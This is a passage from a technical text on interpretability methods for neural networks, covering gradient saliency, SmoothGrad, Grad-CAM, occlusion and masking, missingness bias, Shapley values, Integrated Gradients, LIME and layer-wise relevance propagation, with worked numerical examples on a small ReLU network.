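Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed the backward pass itself. Let y be the total that a ReLU received on the way forward, and R the signal that reaches it on the way back. The three rules in use at the time pass on different signals:

| Method | Signal passed back through the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Gradient | R if y > 0, otherwise 0 |
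| Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

Guided backpropagation was meant to stop signals from units that lower the score, and it produces much sharper pictures than gradient maps. But Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is not a true gradient. In the example network, the score is 1 minus the unit's output, so the signal that reaches the unit is always −1, and guided backpropagation discards it. The method therefore returns 0 for x1 and x2 at every input. This is wrong at (0.3, 0.3, 0), where raising either input raises the score. Each input affects the score through two negative weights, whose product is positive, but the method discards the signal after the first weight, while it is still negative.

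Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, offer an explanation for the sharpness. They analysed a small, untrained image network with random weights. For each patch of the image, the active filters are those that correlate positively with the patch, and the average of many such filters resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up only the active filters with positive output weights, so their contributions reinforce one another and the map approximately reproduces the image, regardless of which class score it is meant to explain. In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative output weights cancel, and the map is noise. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, on the order of a thousand filters are enough to reproduce the image closely.

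The proof does not directly apply to trained weights. But when Nie and colleagues showed a trained network a tabby cat and switched to the scores of randomly chosen classes, the guided maps stayed almost the same, whereas the gradient maps changed a great deal. These guided maps barely depend on the class score, so they cannot explain much about it.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues attributed the speckled look of gradient maps to the rapid fluctuations in slope, and proposed averaging them out. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every component of each copy, computes the gradient at each copy, and takes the mean:

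SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σk ∇f(x + εk), with εk drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov et al. (2017) found that SmoothGrad gave the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image brought little improvement. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with, and they left open whether the noise in the original maps reflected something true about the network.

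In the example network, each noisy copy has a gradient of (1, 1, 0) if x1 + x2 is below 1 and (0, 0, 0) otherwise. Around (1, 1, 0) with σ = 0.5, x1 + x2 has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71, so it falls below 1 with a probability of about 0.08. In the limit of many copies, SmoothGrad therefore gives about 0.08 each to x1 and x2, and 0 to x3. The table compares SmoothGrad with the other methods at two inputs. The values for x2 are the same as for x1, and those for x3 are always 0.

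| Relevance of x1 | At (0.3, 0.3, 0) | At (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.08 |

SmoothGrad is the only one of the four to separate x1 from x3 at (1, 1, 0), but it describes a blurred version of the network. The mean of the gradients equals the gradient of the mean score, so 0.08 is the rate at which the average score over noisy copies would rise if the centre of the noise shifted slightly towards a higher x1. The amount of blur depends on σ. With σ = 1 the figure is 0.24, and with σ = 0.25 it is 0.002. With σ = 0.2, which is 20% of a range from 0 to 1 and the top of the recommended band, it is 0.0002, and 50 copies would return exactly 0 about 99 times in 100. Without σ, a reader can't tell what a smoothed map measures.

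Some noisy copies are also impossible inputs. If the example network's inputs must lie between 0 and 1, (1, 1, 0) is at a corner of the allowed region, so with σ = 0.5 about 89% of the copies have at least one value out of range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such samples as a source of noise in SmoothGrad's maps and adapts the sampling to reduce it. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses further variants, including NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the input.

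### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took gradients with respect to a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, this layer consists of feature maps, coarse grids that record how strongly each filter responds in each place. Write A^k for the k-th map, with Z cells. Grad-CAM first averages the slopes of the class score over the cells of each map to obtain a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to 0:

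αk = (1/Z) Σi,j ∂f/∂A^k(i,j)

Heatmap = ReLU(Σk αk A^k)

This method resembles gradient times input, but it is applied to a hidden layer and averages the slopes first. For the networks they mainly used, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which they stretch over the photograph. For a 224 by 224 pixel input, each cell covers a 16 by 16 block, so the map cannot separate finer details. Unlike guided maps, this map depends on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each mark the corresponding animal.

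Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest marked area of each map and counted an error if the box or the class label was wrong. Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, against 61.1% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues on the same network. The network's labels were wrong 30.4% of the time, which counts toward both rates. This test measures plausibility, because a map does well by marking the object. A faithful map for the husky classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues would have failed it, since that classifier relied on the snow. Grad-CAM maps also looked very similar to maps made by covering parts of the image and recording the change in score, which is better evidence of faithfulness.

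Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the coarse map by a guided-backpropagation map to recover fine detail. If Nie and colleagues are right, much of the added detail comes from the photograph itself.

### Current use

All five methods date from 2013 to 2017, and none has disappeared. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still treat gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family as main branches of the field. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains its classifier with a variant of guided backpropagation, five years after Nie and colleagues' critique.

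*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) evaluates sensitivity and attribution methods, including gradient times input, on a standard model of a chaotic system. It describes layer-wise relevance propagation as better suited to checking which variables the network relies on than to diagnosing the system's instability. Researchers studying a chaotic system may want to know what a tiny change would do, and the gradient is then the right quantity because it measures that effect directly.

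### Changing the gradient without changing the probabilities

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM both usually start from the class score before its conversion into a probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue that this score is meaningless on its own. The conversion, called softmax, is

pi = exp(fi) / Σj exp(fj)

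Adding the same function g(x) to every class score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same at every input, but the gradient of each class score changes by the gradient of g. This holds for any differentiable function g.

Suppose the example network's output is the score for "yes" and the score for "no" is always 0. At (1, 1, 0), the probability of "yes" is about 0.73. Now add 5x3 to both scores. The probability is unchanged and still does not depend on x3, but the gradient of the "yes" score is now (0, 0, 5). A saliency map of that score would mark only x3, even though x3 has no influence on the classifier's probabilities.

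The natural reply is to explain the log probability instead. Its gradient is ∇fi − Σj pj∇fj, in which the contribution of g cancels, as Srinivas and Fleuret's own formulas show. This removes the original objection, but the gradient can become very small. With two classes, the gradient of log p1 equals (1 − p1) times the gradient of f1 − f2, so at a probability of 0.999 it is a thousandth of the gradient of f1 − f2, and small irregularities from training can outweigh it. The difference f1 − f2 is better for explaining why the network preferred one class to another, because g still cancels and the gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident.

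Srinivas and Fleuret anticipate part of this reply. They add a small wave, ε sin(mx), to the training loss, which for a given class is minus its log probability. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. This second argument is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, since the altered function does have those slopes. But it shows that a correct derivative can describe detail too fine for anyone to care about. Averaging the derivative over noise much wider than the wavelength would remove that detail.

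They also ask why gradient maps look sensible at all if they could be arbitrary. They hypothesize that a classifier's scores implicitly model what images of each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this model. To test this, they trained versions of an image classifier with penalties that improved or worsened the implicit model, then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured the remaining accuracy. The gradients were better at finding dispensable pixels when the implicit model was improved, and worse when it was worsened. Surprisingly, the improved networks' gradients were also better than the original network's own gradients at finding pixels the original network could do without. A map can therefore do well on this test partly because it reflects the data, even when it comes from a different network.

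### Do gradients mark discriminative features?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that input components with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. They trained a network, ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients, and made two datasets. One kept only the top-ranked pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked ones, with the rest set to 0. They then trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy of the network trained on bottom-ranked pixels from that of the network trained on top-ranked pixels. A positive difference supports the assumption.

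For a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive. For one trained on pictures of clothing, the ranking was no better than a random one. For standard networks trained on two sets of everyday photographs, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. For networks given adversarial training, which makes them resist small changes to the input, the difference was positive on all four datasets.

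This procedure measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot be conclusive on real data, where nobody knows which features the network relies on. They therefore built images from two blocks, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and one with a fixed pattern that carried no information, and placed the digit at the top or bottom at random. Standard networks classified 99.99% of these images correctly, and their predictions almost never changed when the patterned block was blank. But the networks' gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only that block.

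Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the informative feature appears in other images. They proved that it occurs in a simplified setting. Each input has d blocks, one of the first d/2 carries the signal, and all the others contain slight noise. Training an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer tends towards a certain kind of classifier, and at least one classifier of that kind has a gradient that is equally large on all of the first d/2 blocks and zero on the others. With ten blocks, this gradient marks five equally, although only one carries the signal.

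The best defence of the gradient is that it measures how the score responds to small changes in the input, not where the signal is. A network that must recognise a digit in either position has to respond to changes in both, so large gradients on the patterned block may correctly describe what would happen if strokes began to appear there. Blanking the block left the answer unchanged, but this does not contradict the gradients, because the score can change without changing the answer. On this view, the experiment refutes a common reading of gradient maps but not the derivative itself. The gradient still does not show which part of this image the network relied on. In the simplest version of the theorem's setting, where the noise is zero, gradient times input would mark the correct block and no other, but only because every other block is 0. For the same reason, the method can never mark a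 black ball, whose pixels are also 0.

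## What it means to remove part of an input

The gradient measures only the effect of infinitesimal changes, so a larger change can reveal more. A researcher could test whether the snow in a photograph mattered by removing it, running the network again and comparing the scores, but a network cannot process a photograph with a piece missing.

### Why absence must be defined

A classifier f for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 numbers as input. It cannot run with any missing, so a researcher who removes some must replace them with other numbers. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes this as choosing a second function, F(x, S), which gives a score when only the components in the set S are present. F must equal f when every component is present, and it must not depend on the original values of any that are absent. Many functions meet both conditions,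 and f does not determine which one to use.

The choice affects even the example network. Suppose each of its inputs is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows the score after removing inputs from (1, 1, 0) under three definitions of absence.

| Removed | Set to 0 | Set to the mean, 0.5 | Average over random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
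| x3 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

Removing x1 or x2 alone leaves the score at 1, because the other is enough. A method that removes one component at a time would therefore find nothing relevant, as the gradient does. The same can happen with a photograph of two dogs, where covering either one leaves the other in view.

Removing both inputs takes the score to 0, leaves it at 1 or lowers it to 0.75, depending on how removal is defined. The last two figures differ because scoring the average input gives a different result from averaging the scores of individual inputs. All three figures are correct answers to different questions about the network.

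### What to put in the gap

Write x_S for the components that stay. The common replacements are:

| Replacement | Score after removal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean value | f(x_S, r), with r fixed | What if this part were plain black or grey? |
| Blur | f of the image with this part blurred | Does the score depend on fine detail here? |
| Noise | average of f(x_S, v), with v random | Does the score survive meaningless clutter here? |
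| Marginal draw | average of f(x_S, X′), with X′ taken from other inputs | What if this part came from an unrelated input? |
| Conditional draw | average of f(X) over inputs that match x_S | What score should we expect if we knew only the rest? |
| Generative fill | f(x_S, g), with g produced by another model | What if this part looked the way that model expects? |

Replacing a feature with a fixed value has no effect if the feature already has that value. If x3 had a weight of 5, setting it to 1 would raise the score at (0, 0, 0) from 0 to 1, but removing it by setting it to 0 would change nothing. Replacing pixels with black therefore misses the relevance of a black ball, just as gradient times input does.

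Blurring has the opposite weakness, because it leaves some of the original in place. Covert and colleagues note that it fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. Strictly, it does not meet their definition of removal, since the blurred region still depends on the pixels it replaces. The version of LIME for tabular data also fails the definition, because the category it substitutes must differ from the original. If a feature has only two values, LIME always switches it to the other, so it tests the effect of reversing the feature rather than removing it.

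Noise destroys more of the original but adds edges and textures of its own. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) say that replacing part of an input with a constant, noise or blur can produce an unnatural input. Training may have had little effect on how the network behaves on such inputs, so an explanation that relies on them can be wrong about realistic ones. They prefer to use a generative model to fill the missing region with content that fits its surroundings.

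A model that fills in the removed part makes the picture more natural, but it may put back what the researcher wanted to remove. If the researcher removes a patch of snow from a snowy area, the model will probably fill the gap with snow. The classifier will then still output "wolf", and the patch will seem irrelevant. The result also depends on how this model fills gaps, not only on the network being explained.

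### Occlusion, resampling and random masks

Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion method places a grey square over one part of the image, records the probability of the correct class, and moves the square to the next position. The resulting map shows how far the probability falls at each position. Covert and colleagues list this as replacement with zeros, which is equivalent if pixel values are centred so that zero is grey.

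Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced the grey square with plausible content. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a small patch and a larger patch that contains it.
2. Draw several replacements for the small patch from a probability model of its contents given the surrounding ring of pixels.
3. Run the classifier on each altered image and average the probabilities of the class.
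4. Subtract the logarithm of the new odds from the logarithm of the original odds, both to base 2.
5. Repeat for every position, and give each pixel the average result of all the small patches that covered it.

If removing a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the patch scores about 3.2. A negative score means the patch was evidence against the class. In one photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the correct class, but parts of its body had negative scores, most likely because the classifier treated them as evidence for a white wolf.

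They mostly used patches of 10 by 10 pixels inside patches of 14 by 14, with ten draws each. A 224 by 224 image requires about 460,000 runs of the classifier, which took 20 to 70 minutes depending on the network. Removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, though they had expected none.

*RISE* (2018) removes many regions at once by multiplying the image by a random mask that blacks them out. It records the score and repeats this with many masks. A pixel's relevance is the average score over the masks that kept it. This can reveal redundant evidence, because some masks hide both dogs.

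Suppose each mask keeps each input with probability one half. At (1, 1, 0), the average score is 1 over the masks that keep x1, 1 over those that keep x2, and 0.75 over those that keep x3. So x3 gets a relevance of 0.75, although the network ignores it. The average over all masks is also 0.75, and only the difference from this average is informative. That difference is 0.25 for x1 and x2, and 0 for x3.

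Covert and colleagues found that 26 existing methods, including these three, are each defined by three separate choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to study, and how to summarise the effects of many removals.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour studied | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | change when one part goes |
| Zintgraf and colleagues | conditional draws | prediction | change when one part goes |
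| RISE | zeros | prediction | average when a part stays |
| LIME for images | fixed values, such as grey | prediction | weights of a fitted linear model |
| KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP | marginal draws | prediction | Shapley values |

The three choices can be combined freely, so two heatmaps of the same output can disagree because of any of them. The second choice is easy to overlook. Some methods study the model's error instead of its prediction, so they measure whether a feature made the answer more correct. These methods count a feature as harmful if it pushed the network towards a wrong answer, however strongly it influenced the output.

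### Removing detail by scale

All these methods remove regions. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, remove fine detail from the whole image instead. Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, starts with an image so blurred that it carries no information and sharpens it in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in each pixel by the slope of the score with respect to that pixel, then adds up the products:

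BlurIG at pixel p = ∫ (∂f/∂Lp) (∂Lp/∂α) dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

Here α sets the amount of blur and Lp is the pixel's value at that amount. The contributions of all pixels add up to the score of the sharp image minus the score of the fully blurred one. Because the contributions accumulate as the blur decreases, they also show the scale of the detail that mattered. In one photograph of a steel arch bridge, most of the evidence appeared as the width of the blur shrank from 6 to 3. For a Maltese dog, most of it appeared between 3 and 0, probably because telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail.

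Xu and colleagues chose Gaussian blur because of a theorem from the mathematics of images. Among blurs that treat all directions and scales alike, only the Gaussian never strengthens a peak or trough of brightness as the blur increases, and so never creates a new one. They compare it with Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a baseline. A black baseline understates the importance of dark features, and a baseline of random noise can create new peaks. When Xu and colleagues used a noise baseline to explain the label "starfish", the map marked spots outside the relevant region.

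The theorem concerns brightness, though, not how a network classifies the image. In one experiment, photographs of lemons were blurred until the classifier changed its answer. The blur created no new brightness peaks, but the new label was most often "ping-pong ball".

The paper's best evidence that Blur Integrated Gradients is faithful comes from an image of a container that the network classified as "eggnog". Blur Integrated Gradients marked the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and ordinary integrated gradients marked the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", so the label seems to have been critical. The paper's larger tests compared the maps with regions people had marked, which measures plausibility. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM and a method that works with whole image segments scored higher than Blur Integrated Gradients.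 On retina images, Blur Integrated Gradients came first on one of three measures.

### Marginal or conditional draws

Random draws avoid the choice of a single colour, but they require a choice of distribution. A marginal draw doesn't depend on the rest of the input. Zintgraf and colleagues made such draws by copying the patch at the same position from other photographs. The results can be unnatural. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016) gives the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky. A conditional draw is based on the remaining input, so it would almost always make that pixel blue.

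The definition of removal matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose that x1 and x3 are always equal in the data, take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and are independent of x2. The network's score still does not depend on x3. The input to be explained is (1, 0, 1), which has a score of 1, and x2 = 0 stays known throughout.

| Also known | Marginal draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
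| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With marginal draws, removing x1 lowers the expected score by 0.5 and removing x3 doesn't change it, which matches the formula. With conditional draws, removing either one alone doesn't change the expected score, because its value can be inferred from the other. But once x1 is absent, removing x3 lowers the expected score from 1 to 0.5. A summary that counts such cases, as Shapley values do, assigns equal credit to x1 and x3.

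Conditional draws cannot distinguish this network from one that uses x3 and ignores x1, because they query the network only on inputs that could occur, and on those inputs both networks give identical scores. A bank that used conditional removal to check whether its credit model uses a customer's sex could conclude that it does merely because sex is correlated with a column the model uses.

Marginal draws can distinguish the two networks only by testing the impossible input (0, 0, 1). This is harmless in the example network, but training on these data would not have constrained the score there. Adding the term 10 × ReLU(x3 − x1), which is 0 whenever x1 and x3 are equal, leaves the score of every natural input unchanged but raises the score of (0, 0, 1) to 10. Marginal removal of x1 then gives an average of 5.5, so x1 appears to lower the score by 4.5. This is true of the function but irrelevant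 to every input the network will ordinarily receive. Attackers can also exploit the unconstrained scores on impossible inputs to hide what a model relies on.

Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal, which they argue is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. In the table, anyone who knows that x3 = 1 also knows that x1 = 1, and should therefore expect a score of 1, not 0.5. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers see advantages in marginal removal, which is the default in SHAP's software.

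Their argument is sound if the explanation is meant to show what we can learn about the score from each feature. A faithful explanation, however, cannot assign relevance to an input that the network ignores. Zintgraf and colleagues preferred conditional draws partly because the resulting maps concentrated more on the object. But the method gives less weight to any pixel that its neighbours predict, whether or not the network relies on that pixel, so this concentration does not establish that the maps are more faithful.

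Conditional draws are also hard to obtain. Zintgraf and colleagues assumed that the pixels in a patch follow a multivariate normal distribution, which describes photographs only roughly. Another approach trains a second network to predict the first one's output from incomplete inputs, but the second network's errors carry over into the explanation.

### When the mask becomes evidence

A mask is meant to remove information from an input, but its shape can also add information. If someone blacks out a dog along its outline, the silhouette still shows a dog. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value does not necessarily remove information.

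A mask can also leak the class if the choice of mask depends on the class. Suppose a program hides the left half of every wolf photograph and the right half of every husky photograph. A network trained on the results could label them perfectly by checking which half was black, so its accuracy would not show whether the visible halves contained enough evidence. Any method that trains a network on masks chosen separately for each image runs this risk. Masks drawn at random, without regard to the image, do not reveal the class.

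Even random masks can distort the output of an ordinary classifier. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. With random squares missing from a photograph of a flatworm, the network answered "crossword puzzle", which the mask resembles. Across many photographs with half the squares missing, its answers shifted towards a few classes such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

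Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's answers were largely unrelated to the original object. Filling the squares with average or random colours gave similar results, while blurring them reduced the bias but left some objects recognisable. The answers also changed quickly when the least salient squares were removed first. That finding is weaker than it looks, because the squares were ranked using gradients, which can be a poor guide to what a network relies on. The "crossword puzzle" answers are more convincing evidence of bias, because photographs of flatworms don't contain crossword puzzles.

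The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same images with eight different replacement colours and compared the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed barely more than random ones did. Switching the replacement colour from black to white may therefore change the explanation of the same output.

### Missing patches in transformers

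Vision transformers allow a more literal kind of removal. They divide an image into patches, turn each patch into a token that records its position, and can process any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the patches they wanted to remove. The transformer's prediction usually stayed the same even when large parts of the image were gone, and when it changed, it tended to change to a related class.

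Even a shortened list of tokens is unlike anything in ordinary training, so they also trained a transformer with half the patches missing. It behaved much like the original, which suggests that the original already handled missing patches well. Similar training changed ResNet-50 substantially. This training reduces ResNet-50's bias, but any explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original.

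Transformers can also show missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a transformer to detect tumours in brain scans and blacked out patches instead of dropping their tokens. In one scan, blacking out irrelevant patches changed the answer from "tumor" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. Jain and colleagues had found only mild bias when they blacked out patches for a transformer trained on ImageNet. The narrower medical data might explain the difference, but Sridhar and colleagues say nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the data and the design of the network.

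They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on medical questions with some words replaced by a placeholder, and decision-tree models on tables of medical data. The tree models have a built-in way to handle missing values, but using it made the bias worse on two datasets.

Their remedy leaves the original model unchanged and corrects its class scores, replacing the list of scores z with Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected answer for a masked input matches the model's answer for the complete input. The correction has only six parameters for a two-class model, and it often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. They conclude that the bias is often superficial.

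They measure bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer with and without masks, which limits the evidence for that conclusion. A model that guessed at random on masked inputs, but gave each answer as often as before, would show no bias. The fitting target is also a problem because the correction learns to favour "tumor" even when a mask hides the entire tumour. An explanation based on removal is supposed to detect the drop in that score.

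## Relevance as contribution

Setting both x1 and x2 to 0 at (1, 1, 0) lowers the example network's score by 1, although neither input seems to account for any of that difference when tested alone. Another way to define relevance is to divide such a difference among the features. An explainer chooses a baseline x′ and gives each feature a contribution φi, so that

φ1 + … + φd = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the average score over that distribution replaces f(x′). Completeness makes the contributions account for the whole difference, but it does not determine how to divide it. In the example, shares of 1 and 0 satisfy completeness, as do two halves, so every method needs a further rule.

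### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the payoff of a joint venture among its members. To apply it to a network, let the features be the members and let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. Add the features one at a time, credit each with the change in v when it joins, and average its credit over every possible order:

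φi = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

For the output at (1, 1, 0) with baseline (0, 0, 0), whichever of x1 and x2 is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each is added before the other in half of the orders, so each has relevance 1/2. Adding x3 never changes the score, so its relevance is 0.

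For a given v, Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: the contributions add up to v with all features minus v with none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same contribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets 0.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each contribution is the sum of the contributions under the two.

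The axioms do not help in choosing the value function v, although Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential modelling choice in these methods. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies Shapley's rule to machine-learning models and usually draws values for the absent features from their marginal distribution. If the values are drawn conditional on the present features instead, a feature that the network ignores can still change v, so giving it credit does not violate the dummy axiom.

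Computing exact Shapley values also requires the score for every subset of features. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and fifty have about 10^15, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact values on small decision trees with six to ten features. SHAP ranked the features in the correct order for only 3.53% of 3,200 inputs, although a single swapped pair counted as a failure.

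### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' Integrated Gradients adds all the features gradually and simultaneously. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slopes along the way:

φi = (xi − x′i) ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

Each small step along the line changes the score by the sum of every feature's slope times its movement, so these products add up to the total difference. This argument requires the score to have slopes at almost every point on the line. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that the original claim of completeness was too general for this reason. In a ReLU network, the claim could fail if the line ran along a border between linear regions.

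For the example network, the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) passes through the points (α, α, 0). The slopes for x1 and x2 are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each gets 1/2. The method therefore avoids the saturation that makes the gradient zero at (1, 1, 0).

At (1, 0.5, 0), Shapley values give 0.75 to x1 and 0.25 to x2, while Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3. Both pairs add up to 1, and neither involves a mistake about the network. They differ because the Shapley method adds features one at a time, while Integrated Gradients adds them at the same time.

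The baseline can matter more than the rule. The table shows the contributions of x1, x2 and x3 to the score at (1, 1, 0):

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| uniformly random 0s and 1s | 3/4 on average | 1/8, 1/8, 0 | 1/8, 1/8, 0 |

With baseline (1, 0, 0), the score is already 1, so there is no difference to divide. With random binary baselines, x1 and x2 both start at 0 in a quarter of the draws. Only those draws leave a difference to divide, so each input's share falls from a half to an eighth. The last row shows Integrated Gradients results averaged over the random baselines. The zeros for x1 and x2 are correct as contributions, but they do not mean that the network ignores these inputs.

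### LIME

LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the husky, does not divide a difference directly. It fits a simple model to the network's scores near one input, in six steps:

1. Describe the input by features that can be present or absent, such as patches of a photograph or words in a message.
2. Make many copies of the input with random sets of features removed.
3. Run the network on each copy and record the score.
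4. Give each copy a weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores, with a limit on the number of features, by minimising the weighted squared error.
6. Report the model's coefficients as the features' relevance.

Suppose LIME removes inputs from (1, 1, 0) by setting them to 0, and each removal multiplies a copy's weight by w. With enough copies, the coefficients of x1 and x2 are both w/(1 + w), and that of x3 is 0. If w = 1, every copy counts equally, and the coefficients of x1 and x2 are 1/2 each. If w = 0.1, they are about 0.09 each, because the fit then depends mostly on copies with at most one input missing. The coefficients therefore depend on how quickly the weights fall as more inputs are removed, just as SmoothGrad's result depends on the amount of noise.

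The coefficients add up to 2w/(1 + w), so LIME does not satisfy completeness in general. The linear model can also fit poorly at the input being explained. With w = 1, it predicts 1.25 at (1, 1, 0), where the network's score is 1. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of model but chooses weights that make the coefficients Shapley values. It also forces the model to match the score when every feature is present and when none is, so the coefficients satisfy completeness.

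### Passing contributions back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score itself, one layer at a time. Let ai be the output of unit i, wij the weight on its connection to unit j in the next layer, bj the constant of unit j, and Rj the relevance that unit j has received. The basic rule is

Ri = Σj [ai wij / (Σk ak wkj + bj)] Rj

The denominator is the total that unit j receives, and the constant keeps any relevance that does not go to the units below. Total relevance is therefore the same at every layer, which is the method's conservation rule. A common variant adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by values near zero, but this loses a little relevance.

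In the example network at (1, 1, 0), the score is 1, which is a constant of 1 minus the unit's output of 0. The constant keeps all the relevance, so x1 and x2 get none. Conservation holds, but the result is as uninformative as gradient times input, which the basic rule matches in ReLU networks.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to solve this problem by dividing the change in score from a baseline among the inputs, instead of the score itself. DeepLIFT records every unit's value at the baseline and at the input. At each ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in the total it receives. As the example network moves from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), the total falls from 1 to −1 and the output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. Each of the first two inputs lowers the total by 1, and therefore the output by 1/2. The network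 subtracts that output from 1, so each of these inputs raises the score by 1/2.

With one hidden layer, this gives the same answer as Integrated Gradients. In deeper networks the answers can differ, although Sarpong and Commey report that they converge when the changes in the input are small. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. Consider these two networks:

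f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

f and g give the same score at every input. At (3, 1), the score is 1. With baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives x1 and x2 contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both, because it uses only the slopes of the whole function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. A method without it may give contributions that depend on how the network is wired as well as on the function it computes.

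Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pose a further problem because their attention layers multiply value vectors by attention weights, and both depend on the input. The basic rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, so it doesn't apply to the factors of a product. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, gradient times input assigns the whole product of 2 to each factor, giving a total relevance of 4 instead of 2.

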